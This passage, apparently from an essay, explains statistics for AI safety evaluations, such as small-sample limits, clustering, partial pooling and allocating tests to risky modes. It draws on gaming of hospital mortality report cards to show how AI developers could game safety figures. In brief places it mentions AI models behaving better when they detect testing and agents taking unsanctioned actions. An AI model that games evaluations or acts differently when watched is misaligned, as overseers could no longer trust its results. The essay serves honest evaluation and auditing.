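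A cluster of failures also doesn't give a failure rate, because it leaves out the successes. If 30 of an agent's failures involve expired passwords, the evaluator still has to find out how many runs with expired passwords went well. One solution is to label new runs by whether they fit the cluster's description, then measure the failure rate among those that do. The runs should be new because a group that stood out in a search for failures probably looks worse in the original runs than it really is.

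None of these methods can find a mode that is missing from the data. Before the incidents of 2026, Anthropic's safety tests included no hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real, so no search of the results could have shown how its models behave in one. Records of real use can help fill such gaps. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) searches the logs of autonomous systems for types of failure, but logs contain only failures that have already happened.

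### What a small sample can rule out

The main argument against dividing results finely is that small groups give noisy failure rates. If an agent fails in 10 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate is about 11% to 33%. That is enough to reject the agent if the limit is 1%, but not to tell whether it fails twice as often as an agent that failed in 5 of 50.

A clean record is even easier to misread. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

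p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. If 50 runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. An evaluator needs about 300 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If one run fails, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,700 runs. Showing that all 64 cells are below 0.1% would take at least 192,000 runs. With only four tasks, the number AgentHarm supplied on leaks, a perfect result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

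Evaluators often don't publish such ranges. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes leaving out any measure of uncertainty as part of the status quo in AI evaluation.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

The rule of three assumes that every run is a new, independent test. The commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. If all 720 were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.4%. But if an attack either always works or never does, the nine repeats add no information, so the effective sample is 72 and the limit is about 4%.

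The repeats do add some information when an attack works only some of the time. An attack that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The right limit therefore lies between 0.4% and 4%, depending on how much the scenarios differ. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that the 72 scenarios do not represent.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction that social scientists developed for data of this kind. It starts from the ordinary standard error, SE, which measures how far an average is likely to be from the true value by chance. The clustered standard error is

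SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

Here sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, n is the number of questions, and the sum covers every pair of different questions from the same group, counted in both orders. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the uncertainty grows. Miller tried the correction on Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so nine DROP questions gave about as much information as one independent question. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

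The formula does not help when nothing has failed. Every score then equals the average, so both standard errors are zero and the result looks certain. In that case, it is safer to apply the rule of three to the number of scenarios.

Miller also shows how little repeated runs can add. Suppose the success rates for different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Running each question K times then multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by (1 + 2/K)/3. With K = 10, the variance falls to 40% of its original value. Running 72 scenarios ten times each would therefore be as informative as running 180 different scenarios once each, but would take four times as many runs. Writing new scenarios takes work, but it is often a better use of effort than repeating old ones.

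### False alarms when there are many modes

Suppose all 64 cells have the same true failure rate, and the company tests at the 5% level whether each cell's rate is higher than the rest. It should expect about three false alarms, since 64 × 0.05 = 3.2. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 96%. The company could then lose weeks looking for the cause of a difference that arose by chance.

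The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. *Design Behaviour Codes (DBCs)* (2026), a safety benchmark for language models, makes 60 comparisons, so it uses a threshold of about 0.08% for each. Software such as *evalci* (2026) now corrects AI results for multiple comparisons and clustering, using statistical methods that are decades old.

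Reducing false alarms also makes it easier to miss a dangerous mode. If the normal failure rate is 2% and a cell has 50 tests, four failures are enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for 64 cells raises that threshold to six. A mode that fails 10% of the time would then set off the alarm in only 38% of cases, compared with 75% without the correction.

In safety testing, missing such a mode is usually worse than checking a false alarm, so the company can keep the 5% threshold for a first pass and test the flagged cells again with new scenarios. The second test should reduce the expected number of false alarms from 3.2 to 3.2 × 0.05 = 0.16.

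### League tables and funnel plots

Newspapers that rank hospitals by death rate have the same problem. In *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, Tu and Gilthorpe (2007) re-examined a ranking of 152 English hospital trusts by their standardised mortality ratios for 2005–06. The *Daily Telegraph* had reported that the George Eliot Hospital, one of the smaller hospitals, might be the most dangerous in England, with 43% more deaths than expected.

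Small hospitals have more extreme death rates because chance matters more in small samples. Tu and Gilthorpe give the example of hospitals with a true death rate of 10%. One that performs 100 operations a year will usually report a rate between 4% and 16%, while one that performs 500 will usually report between 7.3% and 12.7%. If small and large hospitals are equally good, most of those at the top and bottom of a table ranked by death rate will be small.

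In the English ranking, none of the 27 largest trusts was among the ten best or the ten worst. Trusts with fewer than 65,000 admissions made up 45% of all trusts, but eight of the ten worst and five of the ten best. Chance alone would be as likely to put small trusts at the top as at the bottom, so some of them may really have been worse. One of the eight was Mid Staffordshire, where the poor care was real. A bad result from a small sample may be real, so it is worth investigating before drawing a conclusion.

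A funnel plot shows this uncertainty. Each hospital is a point, with its number of cases on the horizontal axis and its death rate or SMR on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the average, and curved limits above and below it mark the range that chance would normally produce. The limits are far apart for small hospitals and close together for large ones, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

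The statistician David Spiegelhalter developed the funnel plot as a way to compare hospitals. According to the University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, an account of its own professor's work, the plot's limits usually contain 95% and 99.8% of results, and funnel plots have become standard in the National Health Service. Funnel plots can also reveal problems that a ranking misses. Tu and Gilthorpe found that several large trusts had more deaths than chance could easily explain, but did not rank among the worst ten because small trusts had more extreme figures.

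If an AI system fails 2% of its tests on average, a mode with 50 tests would need six failures (12%) to cross the outer limit. A mode with 5,000 tests would cross it at a failure rate of about 2.6%.

Hospitals' results vary more than chance predicts, because risk adjustment is never perfect. Spiegelhalter therefore allows for some ordinary variation in underlying risk, which stops the limits from narrowing indefinitely as hospitals get larger. If an AI evaluator did the same, too large an allowance could make a real difference between modes look normal.

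Even a typical mode can be too dangerous, so a company that wants to approve one can draw the funnel's central line at its own limit instead of at the average. By the rule of three, a mode needs about 150 clean runs to fall convincingly below a limit of 2%. A mode with only 50 clean runs would be inside the funnel, so nobody would know yet whether it is safe enough.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between giving every mode its own rate and giving all modes the same one. It moves each mode's estimate towards the average and moves the smallest modes furthest. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a version for AI evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute. They recommend it especially for tests of agents, which may provide fewer than 20 results each because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. Applied to failures, the method works as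 follows:

1. Count the failures fₖ among the nₖ tests of each mode, and treat them as the product of an unknown failure rate pₖ.
2. Convert each rate to log-odds, θₖ = ln(pₖ/(1 − pₖ)), a scale without upper or lower limits.
3. Assume that the values of θₖ for all modes come from one bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ.
4. Choose prior distributions, which state how plausible different values of μ and σ are before anyone sees the data.
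5. Estimate μ, σ and all the failure rates together. If the modes turn out to be similar, σ is small and the estimates move a long way towards the average. If the modes differ widely, σ is large and they hardly move.

A simpler formula gives a good idea of the result:

estimate for mode k = (fₖ + m × a) / (nₖ + m)

Here a is the average failure rate, and m is how many tests the evidence from the other modes counts as. Suppose many modes fail about 1% of the time, so a is 1%, and suppose m is 100. One other mode fails in 20% of its tests.

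| Tests of the dangerous mode | Failures | Its own rate | Estimate with partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 7.3% |
| 500 | 100 | 20% | 16.8% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 19.6% |

This improves the estimates for most modes. A mode with a true failure rate of 1% that happened to fail two of 50 tests would get an estimate of 2% instead of 4%. Partial pooling therefore removes many false alarms, and Luettgau and colleagues argue that it needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons. But the formula also attributes part of the dangerous mode's failures to bad luck, so a company with a 5% limit would approve that mode after ten tests.

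The full method would do better with clear evidence that modes differ. If the rates were as far apart as in the earlier dilution example, σ would be large and the estimates would barely move. The danger is greatest when one small, risky mode is among many similar, safe ones.

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. HiBayES avoids that distortion by putting overall performance midway between the two subjects' scores. But each subject has more than a thousand answers, so this example cannot show how the method treats an outlying subject with few answers.

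The prior matters more when samples are small. The prior in this example gives a 95% probability that σ is below about 0.2. If the average failure rate were 1%, a σ of 0.2 would put 95% of modes between about 0.7% and 1.5%. The large samples overrode the prior here, but 50 tests of a dangerous mode might be too few to do so. Luettgau and colleagues advise evaluators to check beforehand what patterns their priors imply. For deployment modes, a sensible prior has to allow for rates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

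### Small hospitals that looked average

Medicare's Hospital Compare website used partial pooling to estimate hospitals' death rates after heart attacks. Many hospitals treated few heart attack patients, so pooling moved their estimates close to the national average. But patients at small hospitals are generally more likely to die than similar patients at large ones. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) examined 208,157 heart attack patients and found that the model significantly underestimated deaths at small hospitals.

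George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, explain that this was hard to see because no single small hospital had enough patients to show that its estimate was wrong. But when they added up the predictions for all small hospitals, the total was clearly too low. They reject the common belief that partial pooling can do no harm, since pooling improves estimates only if it moves them towards the right value.

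In *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings*, Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues (2020) measured the error for heart valve replacements at 1,166 hospitals. A ratio of 1 means a hospital had as many deaths as expected for its patients.

| Operations per hospital | Actual deaths divided by expected deaths | Median ratio after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | 1.90 | 1.02 |
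| 25 to 49 | 1.37 | 0.98 |
| 50 to 124 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

The smallest hospitals had almost twice as many deaths as expected, but the typical one was estimated to be about average. When Glance and colleagues instead moved each estimate towards the average for hospitals with a similar number of operations, the median estimates no longer differed significantly from the actual ratios of observed to expected deaths. Of 93 very small hospitals that had received three stars out of five, 56 dropped to one or two.

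Glance and colleagues nevertheless defend Medicare's method for hospitals with at least 25 cases, the minimum for publication, because both methods gave about nine in ten of them the same star rating. Star ratings are too coarse for this agreement to be fully reassuring. Hospitals with 25 to 49 operations had 37% more deaths than expected, yet the standard method estimated slightly fewer deaths than expected for the typical one.

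An AI evaluator could likewise adjust the estimate for a small unattended mode towards other unattended modes instead of towards chat, if there is good data on at least some of those modes. The check that exposed the hospital error may be impossible, because it needed thousands of small hospitals and a developer with one unusual mode has no similar group to combine. That developer should also examine the mode's own failures before relying on the adjusted estimate.

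### Moving tests to the risky modes

More tests of a small mode provide evidence about that mode, while partial pooling borrows evidence from others. A developer can often get the extra tests without running more in total. To estimate the overall failure rate in use as precisely as possible, it should choose the number of tests in each mode in proportion to

uₖ √( pₖ(1 − pₖ) / cₖ )

where uₖ is the mode's share of use, pₖ its failure rate and cₖ the cost of one test. The table applies this rule to the invented suite of 10,000 tests, with use shares of 60%, 30% and 10% and equal costs.

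| Mode | Failure rate | Original tests | Tests under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.2% | 9,500 | 2,460 |
| Supervised tool use | 2% | 450 | 3,860 |
| Unattended runs | 20% | 50 | 3,680 |

The margin of error for the overall rate in use, 2.72%, shrinks from about ±1.2 percentage points to ±0.2. The confidence interval for unattended runs narrows to roughly 19% to 21%. The interval for chat widens from 0.13–0.31% to 0.09–0.47%, which makes no difference to a company with a limit of 1%. But the suite's pooled failure rate rises from 0.38% to 8.2%, because more of the tests are now in the risky modes.

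The allocation also depends on the cost of each test. If an unattended run costs 100 times as much as a chat test, the ratio of unattended runs to chat tests under the rule is a tenth of what it would be at equal cost. The developer needs rough failure rates to apply the rule, so it has to start with a small trial. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding tests until each confidence interval reaches a width chosen in advance.

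The best allocation of tests also depends on the decision. If a company only wants to know whether unattended runs fail more than 1% of the time, 10 failures in 50 runs are enough to answer that, and it can use the remaining tests on other modes. Modes with few or no failures need far more testing before anyone can call them safe. At an assumed $200 a run, 3,000 clean runs would cost $600,000. A company that can afford only 50 has to decide whether to accept a failure rate that could be as high as 6% or keep a person approving the agent's actions.

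## Gaming of published figures

A company that can afford only a few tests of a risky mode also has a motive to leave that mode out of its results, since a bad figure can drive customers away. Gaming means improving a published figure without improving what it should measure. Heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania have faced accusations of gaming since the early 1990s, and theirs is the best-studied case.

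### Four ways to improve a figure

A provider can game its published figures by selecting its cases, reclassifying them, excluding a stratum, or moving bad outcomes outside the measurement period. Suppose a hospital operates on 900 low-risk patients, of whom 1% die, and 100 high-risk patients, of whom 20% die. Both rates match the reference rates, so the hospital's SMR is 1. The table shows how each kind of gaming would change its published figures.

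| What the hospital does | Deaths counted | Patients counted | Death rate | SMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports everything | 29 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1.00 |
| Selects: turns away the 50 sickest patients | 14 | 950 | 1.5% | 0.74 |
| Reclassifies: records 100 low-risk patients as high-risk | 29 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.60 |
| Excludes: leaves out all high-risk patients | 9 | 900 | 1.0% | 1.00 |
| Moves outcomes: discharges ten dying patients | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% | 0.66 |

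The second row assumes that the 50 sickest patients have a 30% risk of death and the other high-risk patients a 10% risk, while the adjustment assigns 20% to all of them. If the hospital turned away 50 high-risk patients at random, its death rate would fall but its SMR would stay at about 1. Selection therefore improves an adjusted figure only if doctors know something about their patients that is not included in the statistical model, which is usually true. Leaving out the high-risk patients does not change this hospital's SMR because the hospital treats them as well as the average hospital does, but it would lower the SMR of a hospital that treated them worse than average.

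### The fall in deaths in New York

New York's risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41%, from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992, according to a study that Leivaditis and colleagues describe as one of the most influential on public reporting. But figures in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes* (Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues, 2016) show that the unadjusted rate fell by only 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. If both sets of figures are right, the average risk that hospitals recorded for their patients must have risen by about a third in three years.

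*Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 2* (Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2017) cites a study by Green and Wintfeld showing that hospitals recorded much more illness among bypass patients between 1989 and 1991. The recorded share with kidney failure rose from 0.4% to 2.8%, with congestive heart failure from 1.7% to 7.6%, and with chronic lung disease from 6.9% to 17.4%. The share whose hearts pumped weakly rose much less, from 18.9% to 22.2%. Green and Wintfeld suspected that some hospitals were exaggerating their patients' illnesses, a practice called upcoding, to raise the hospitals' expected deaths.

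Mark Chassin, who had helped develop the reporting system, and his colleagues replied that most of the increase came from changes in the definitions. Hospitals had also recorded too little illness in 1989, and the figures stabilized once the state corrected this. If they are right, few hospitals cheated, but the 41% still exaggerates the improvement, because patients did not become sicker as fast as the records suggest. The state's own researchers did find that some hospitals had inflated risk factors or omitted some patients who died.

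Upcoding cannot explain the fall in the unadjusted rate. A Duke University study used Medicare records for patients aged 65 or over to compare New York with the rest of the country. From 1987 to 1992, deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally, according to California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE*. The researchers also looked for signs that surgeons were refusing difficult patients. The share of New Yorkers who went to another state for the operation fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and elderly heart attack patients in New York became more likely to have a bypass. But the data did not cover younger patients and ended in 1992, when surgeons had had little time to change whom they accepted.

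### Dranove and colleagues' study

The Duke researchers measured the death rate among patients who had surgery. If surgeons turn away the patients most likely to die, that rate falls even if no surgeon operates any better. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) avoided this problem by also studying every elderly Medicare patient admitted with a heart attack from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, so hospitals have little control over which of these patients they admit.

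They compared the trend in New York and Pennsylvania, which had both introduced report cards on bypass surgery, with the trend elsewhere:

effect = (change in New York and Pennsylvania) − (change in other states)

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes national trends but assumes that the two groups of states would otherwise have changed alike. The study measured how ill patients had been by hospital spending on them in the year before admission. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending fell by 7.0% for bypass patients in the two report card states and hardly changed for bypass patients in other states. For heart attack patients, it rose by 8 to 9% in both groups. In the full analysis, report cards lowered the severity of illness among bypass patients by about 4 to 5%, but not among heart attack patients. Surgeons were therefore operating on healthier people, although the population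 who might need surgery had not become healthier.

Report cards also changed which hospitals treated which patients. Heart attack patients within each hospital became more alike, and teaching hospitals received more of the severely ill. The severity of bypass patients stayed roughly constant at teaching hospitals but fell by about 11 to 19% at others. This shift could benefit patients if teaching hospitals are better at treating difficult cases.

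Overall, the sickest patients' health still suffered. Heart attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year were about 2.3 percentage points more likely to return with heart failure, compared with an average rate of 9.4%, and about 0.5 points more likely to have another heart attack. Their death rate rose by about 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but did not rise significantly in the other. Healthier patients had more bypass operations and gained little from them.

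When Dranove and colleagues counted only bypass patients, as earlier researchers had done, report cards appeared to cut deaths within a year by about one percentage point. The same records gave the opposite impression with a different denominator. An AI developer would face the same problem if it counted only the tasks its agent had agreed to attempt.

The weakest part of the study is its measure of illness. About seven in ten heart attack patients had no hospital spending in the previous year, so the measure cannot distinguish between them. Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*, call the measure idiosyncratic. However, the finding of worse outcomes among previously hospitalised patients does not depend on the amount spent, and it held when the comparison included only three neighbouring states. Dranove and colleagues warn that they measured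 at most the first four years, and that long-run benefits could be large if weak surgeons stopped operating and others improved.

### Surgeons who refused patients

Records of operations do not include the people surgeons refused, so some researchers asked the surgeons. In a 1997 survey of New York heart surgeons by Burack and colleagues, 62% of respondents said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, mainly because of public reporting. (Shahian and colleagues report 67%.) The surgeons were also more likely to refuse such a patient than an equally risky patient with a tear in the aorta. The state did not publish results for operations to repair these tears. In Pennsylvania, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them.

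Chassin and colleagues pointed to contrary evidence in the state's records, where the number of bypass patients with a predicted risk of death above 7.5% rose from 804 in 1990 to 1,391 in 1992. However, the predictions relied on risk factors recorded by hospitals, so upcoding or better recording would also have increased the number. Age is much harder to exaggerate, and the share of New York's Medicare bypass patients aged over 80 rose from 7% in 1987 to 11% in 1992. This is better evidence that surgeons were not avoiding risky patients in general.

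The survey and the state totals may both be right. In data for 1990 to 1992, 87 surgeons each operated on about 170 bypass patients a year, 12 or 13 of them high-risk. If 62% of surgeons had each refused one high-risk patient a year, they would have turned away about one high-risk patient in 20, and one bypass patient in 270 overall. A change this small could easily go unnoticed in state totals. Some of the refused patients presumably found another surgeon, perhaps a better one, since high-risk patients in New York tended to have surgeons with lower adjusted death rates.

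Surgeons may have been wrong to think that refusing patients would improve their scores. About 16% of New York's high-risk bypass patients died, but after risk adjustment their death rate was 2.94%, slightly below the 3.02% for everyone else. Shahian and colleagues take this as evidence that the adjustment protected surgeons who accepted difficult cases, but the evidence is weaker because surgeons had already chosen whom to accept. If they had refused the patients who were sicker than the records showed, the remaining high-risk patients would have done better than predicted.

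### Angioplasty and the shock exclusion

Evidence that doctors avoided risky patients is stronger for angioplasty, in which a cardiologist opens a blocked artery from the inside. Several states publish death rates for this procedure too. Waldo and colleagues compared heart attack patients in New York and Massachusetts, which published results, with those in six north-eastern states that did not. Shahian and colleagues report that, in this study, the odds of having an angioplasty were 19% lower in the two reporting states. Among patients who had one, the odds of death were 29% lower in the reporting states, but among all heart attack patients they were 21% higher. The published figure covers only treated patients, so it would have made the reporting states look safer.

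The states could have differed in other ways. Another study also found fewer angioplasties where results were public, but it found no difference in overall deaths after heart attacks between reporting and non-reporting states. In a survey of New York cardiologists, 79% of respondents said report cards influenced whether they offered angioplasty to high-risk patients, and 88% believed colleagues were gaming the figures or upcoding.

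The concern was greatest for patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts pump too little blood to keep their organs working. Many die even with treatment, but opening the artery early gives them the best chance of survival. In 2006 New York began openly excluding the most severe of these cases from its published angioplasty figures, so that doctors would no longer have a reason to avoid treating them. Cardiologists performed 83 angioplasties on patients in cardiogenic shock in 2005 and an average of 139 a year over the next three years.

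McCabe and colleagues compared New York with four other states. Their study covered 45,977 heart attack patients in shock, a quarter of them in New York, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The share of New York's patients who had an angioplasty rose from 30.5% before the exclusion to 39.7% afterwards, and the share who died in hospital fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. After adjustment, the risk of death fell by 24% in New York and 9% in the other states.

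The exclusion may not have caused the whole change. A second study matched 2,126 patients in New York and Michigan. Michigan did not publish results, yet its angioplasty rate rose from 41.2% to 57.8% between 2002–2005 and the period from 2008, while New York's rose only from 31.1% to 40.7% (Healio, 2016). Michigan was also one of McCabe's comparison states, but those states as a group did not show a faster rise than New York. Still, New York's cardiologists said in a survey that the exclusion had made them more willing to treat such patients, according to *Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions*.

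The exclusion covered only about 0.25% of New York's angioplasties in its first three years, but small groups can account for many of the deaths. In Massachusetts, 96 patients who were in a coma, on mechanical support or undergoing resuscitation made up 1.7% of those who had an angioplasty for shock or a major heart attack, but more than a fifth of the deaths. Massachusetts kept these patients in its published figures and added their condition to the risk model. Shock patients had fallen from 2.28% to 1.29% of angioplasties between 2003 and 2005, but their share rose again to 1.7% by 2007. Better adjustment may therefore encourage doctors to accept risky patients without removing them from the published figures.

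New York later also planned to stop publishing individual doctors' death rates for emergency angioplasty, starting with a report due at the end of 2023, but to keep these cases in the hospital figures, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York drops emergency PCI cases from physician-level reports*. The reasons were again avoidance of high-risk patients and upcoding.

### The overall effect of publication

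Campanella and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of public reporting. Fourteen found a positive effect, nine no significant effect, three mixed effects, and one, by Dranove and colleagues, a negative effect. Combined results from the ten studies with enough data suggested that public reporting reduced the risk of death by 15% (95% confidence interval 8% to 21%). However, results varied greatly between studies, and the reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as low.

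The estimate was smaller, at 9%, in studies that compared different hospitals during the same period. These designs better separate the effect of publication from general improvements in medicine, although the difference between the two groups of studies could be due to chance. Several of the ten studies also measured deaths only among patients who had a procedure, so if hospitals had refused the procedure to dying patients, these studies would have counted that as an improvement.

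Hospitals may not need published figures to improve. In Ontario, deaths after bypass surgery fell by 29% when hospitals began to receive confidential reports on their results, but did not fall further after the reports became public. Confidential feedback gives doctors less reason to game the figures, though it cannot help patients choose a hospital.

Some of the improvement in New York came from changes that report cards should encourage. Cutler found, in data from 1991 to 1999, that hospitals with poor results lost relatively healthy patients to competitors and later reduced their risk-adjusted death rates. MDedge reports that 20% of surgeons in the worst quarter stopped performing bypasses after a report card appeared, compared with 5% of the others. In Massachusetts, adjusted death rates after bypass surgery were consistently below the national rate from 2003 to 2014, and evidence of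 avoidance of high-risk patients was inconclusive (Shahian, 2019).

In a 2026 narrative review, Leivaditis and colleagues conclude that public reporting has brought "modest but meaningful" improvements, and that its most consistently documented side effect is avoidance of risky patients. They did not formally assess the quality of each study. Shahian and colleagues, who are heart surgeons, agree that avoidance occurs but find the evidence much more convincing for angioplasty than for surgery. The benefits and the harm can both be real, because they may affect different patients.

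### The same four ways in AI testing

AI developers could use any of these methods to improve a safety score. There is evidence of some of the same distortions in published results, but no evidence of an intention to mislead.

A developer can lower its pooled failure rate by adding easy chat tests. In the dilution example, another 10,000 chat tests with a failure rate of 0.05% would reduce the pooled rate from 0.38% to about 0.22%. No study appears to have documented a developer doing this to a safety score, and OpenAI deliberately uses difficult prompts, which raises its reported failure rates.

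Selective reporting is documented for capability scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking people to vote between pairs of anonymous answers. The site let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

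Choosing the best of many results improves the reported score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer runs 500 safety tests on each of 27 versions, and every version has a true failure rate of 5%. By chance alone, the lowest of the 27 measured rates will be about 3% on average. Readers who see only the published result can't allow for this because they don't know about the other 26. Developers could select safety scores this way, although no comparable study shows that they have.

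A developer could reclassify an agent task as chat. If the developer in the example counted its 50 unattended runs as chat, the chat failure rate would rise only from 0.2% to 0.3%, and the 20% failure rate for unattended runs would disappear from the results. This is only a possibility, but labels can also mislead unintentionally. Most of Gringras's recorded ReAct runs involved no tool call, so counting them all as tests of tool use would include many runs that produced only text.

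The third way, leaving out a mode, has a documented example. OpenAI's main replay experiments left out Codex. OpenAI was not hiding the omission, since it disclosed it and later replayed Codex tasks as well. But a reader who saw only the headline result could still assume that it covered agents. In the invented example, leaving out unattended runs would reduce the pooled rate from 0.38% to 0.28%, a change probably too small to make readers suspect a missing mode.

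The fourth way is to shift bad outcomes outside the period that the figure covers. Hospital figures that count only deaths before discharge improve when patients die at home instead. A programme in Cleveland published hospital death rates during the 1990s, and deaths in hospital fell for most of the conditions it covered, but Campanella and colleagues note that deaths soon after discharge rose. Deaths within 30 days fell for only two conditions and increased for stroke. This does not prove gaming, because hospitals may have been discharging patients earlier for other reasons, but the published figure was misleading either way.

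For AI, the window includes the safeguards that were on during the test as well as the period it covered. Suppose a classifier stops nine in ten failures in unattended runs, cutting the failure rate in a test from 20% to 2%. If half of users run the agent without the classifier, the failure rate in use is 11%. Published results have gaps of this kind. The commissioned test's perfect result applies to Claude Code in auto mode, but many sessions start in bypassPermissions mode. Anthropic disclosed both facts, so concealment is an unlikely explanation. A similar gap arises without any decision by the developer when a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better as a result.

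Harm can also appear after a test has ended. UK AISI noticed its agents' unsanctioned actions three days after the first one, so a score calculated at the end of each run would not have included them.

Avoiding risk has different consequences in surgery and in AI deployment. A surgeon who refuses a dying patient to protect a published score may let the patient die. But a developer that withdraws an unattended mode because its failure rate looks bad may prevent harm, provided that users don't switch to something worse. Pressure from published figures is therefore less worrying when it changes what developers sell than when it changes what they test.

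### Drawing the boundaries between modes

Publishing a failure rate for each mode makes it harder to hide a dangerous mode in the average, but it also gives developers a reason to merge or split modes in their own favour.

Suppose the developer in the example defines "agent use" as any run with tools. Its 450 supervised runs and 50 unattended runs then count as one mode, which fails in 19 of 500 runs (3.8%). A company that accepts failure rates up to 5% would approve unattended use, although unattended runs fail 20% of the time. A loose definition of supervision has the same effect. If one approval at the start of a ten-hour run makes the whole run "supervised", the supervised figure includes work that nobody checked.

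A developer can hide a problem by splitting results into samples too small to reveal it. Ten failures in 50 unattended runs are enough to show that the failure rate exceeds 10%. If the developer divides these runs into five modes of ten runs each, with two failures in each mode, every mode's 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%. The developer could then truthfully write that no mode had a failure rate significantly above 10%. If a publication rule required at least 25 cases, as Medicare's does for hospitals, none of the five figures would be published.

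These tricks are easier to detect than dilution in a pooled rate, as long as the developer publishes its definitions and the counts for each mode. A reader can add the five small modes back together. Separating merged modes requires more data, but a reader can at least see that modes were merged if one definition covers both supervised and unattended runs. Reporting by mode therefore allows new kinds of gaming but removes an easier one.

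### Hospital remedies that carry over

Shahian and colleagues compare nine remedies for avoidance and judge that better data, risk models and measures are the most resistant to gaming. Audits are central to this approach. Auditors compare the cases a hospital submits with its operating room logs to check that it has not left out patients who died. They can also check deaths against government records and read the files of patients whose recorded condition has a large effect on the score. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons, which runs a national database of heart operations, audits 10% of participants each year and finds that 96 to 97% of the data are accurate.

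An AI auditor would similarly need a log of every run and its settings, including runs the developer stopped early or repeated. Computing bills or server records could provide an independent count, like the operating room log. Even a developer trying to be thorough can leave gaps, as Anthropic did in its first search for incidents.

Checking outcomes would be harder for an AI auditor than for a hospital auditor, because death records exist for hospital patients but no outside registry lists an AI system's failures. The AI auditor would have to regrade a sample of runs, preferably with people as well as models. Automated judges and human annotators often disagreed in the joint government exercise, so matching the developer's own grades would not prove those grades correct.

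Fixed definitions would also help. The dispute over New York's risk factors was hard to settle because the definitions changed at the same time as hospitals gained a reason to record more illness. If a developer changes what counts as unattended use between two versions of a model, readers cannot tell whether the model improved. The developer could avoid this by applying both the old and new definitions to one set of results. AI products change much faster than heart operations, so the developer would have to do this often.

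Publishing exclusions would also work for AI evaluations, but only if someone checks them. Massachusetts allowed hospitals to exclude angioplasty patients whose exceptional risk the statistical model did not cover. In 2009 a committee of experts accepted only 7 of the 26 cases that hospitals submitted, and in the report for 2014 only 18% qualified. The hospitals may have misunderstood the rule or abused it. An AI developer that excludes runs because of "technical faults" could publish how many it excluded from each mode and let an outsider read those runs.

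Auditors who check submitted cases cannot find patients who never had an operation. Dranove and colleagues therefore suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of only those who had a procedure. California and Wisconsin already published death rates by illness, and the study found no robust evidence of selection there. However, those reports used less detailed data and may have had little influence. Shahian and colleagues warn that reporting by illness would be difficult for illnesses with many possible treatments.

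Gaming would be easier to prevent with AI, because evaluators can run the same fixed list of tasks in every deployment mode. If they count every assigned task, including those the agent refused or never finished, the developer has little room to select which results are included. The developer could still choose an easy list, so someone else would have to write or sample at least part of it.

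## How to report safety results by mode

A fixed list of tasks limits what a developer can leave out, but readers also need to see how the system did in each deployment mode. Some developers already publish results by mode in their system cards. These cards also help to check the weakest premise of the argument against pooling, that people rely on one pooled rate to decide whether to use a system.

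### What system cards report now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, gives separate results for conversation, coding, controlling a computer through its screen, and web browsing. The table covers tests of harmful user requests and prompt injection. The prompt injection figures are for the model with extended reasoning on.

| Mode | What counts as a failure | Tests | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
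|---|---|---|---|---|
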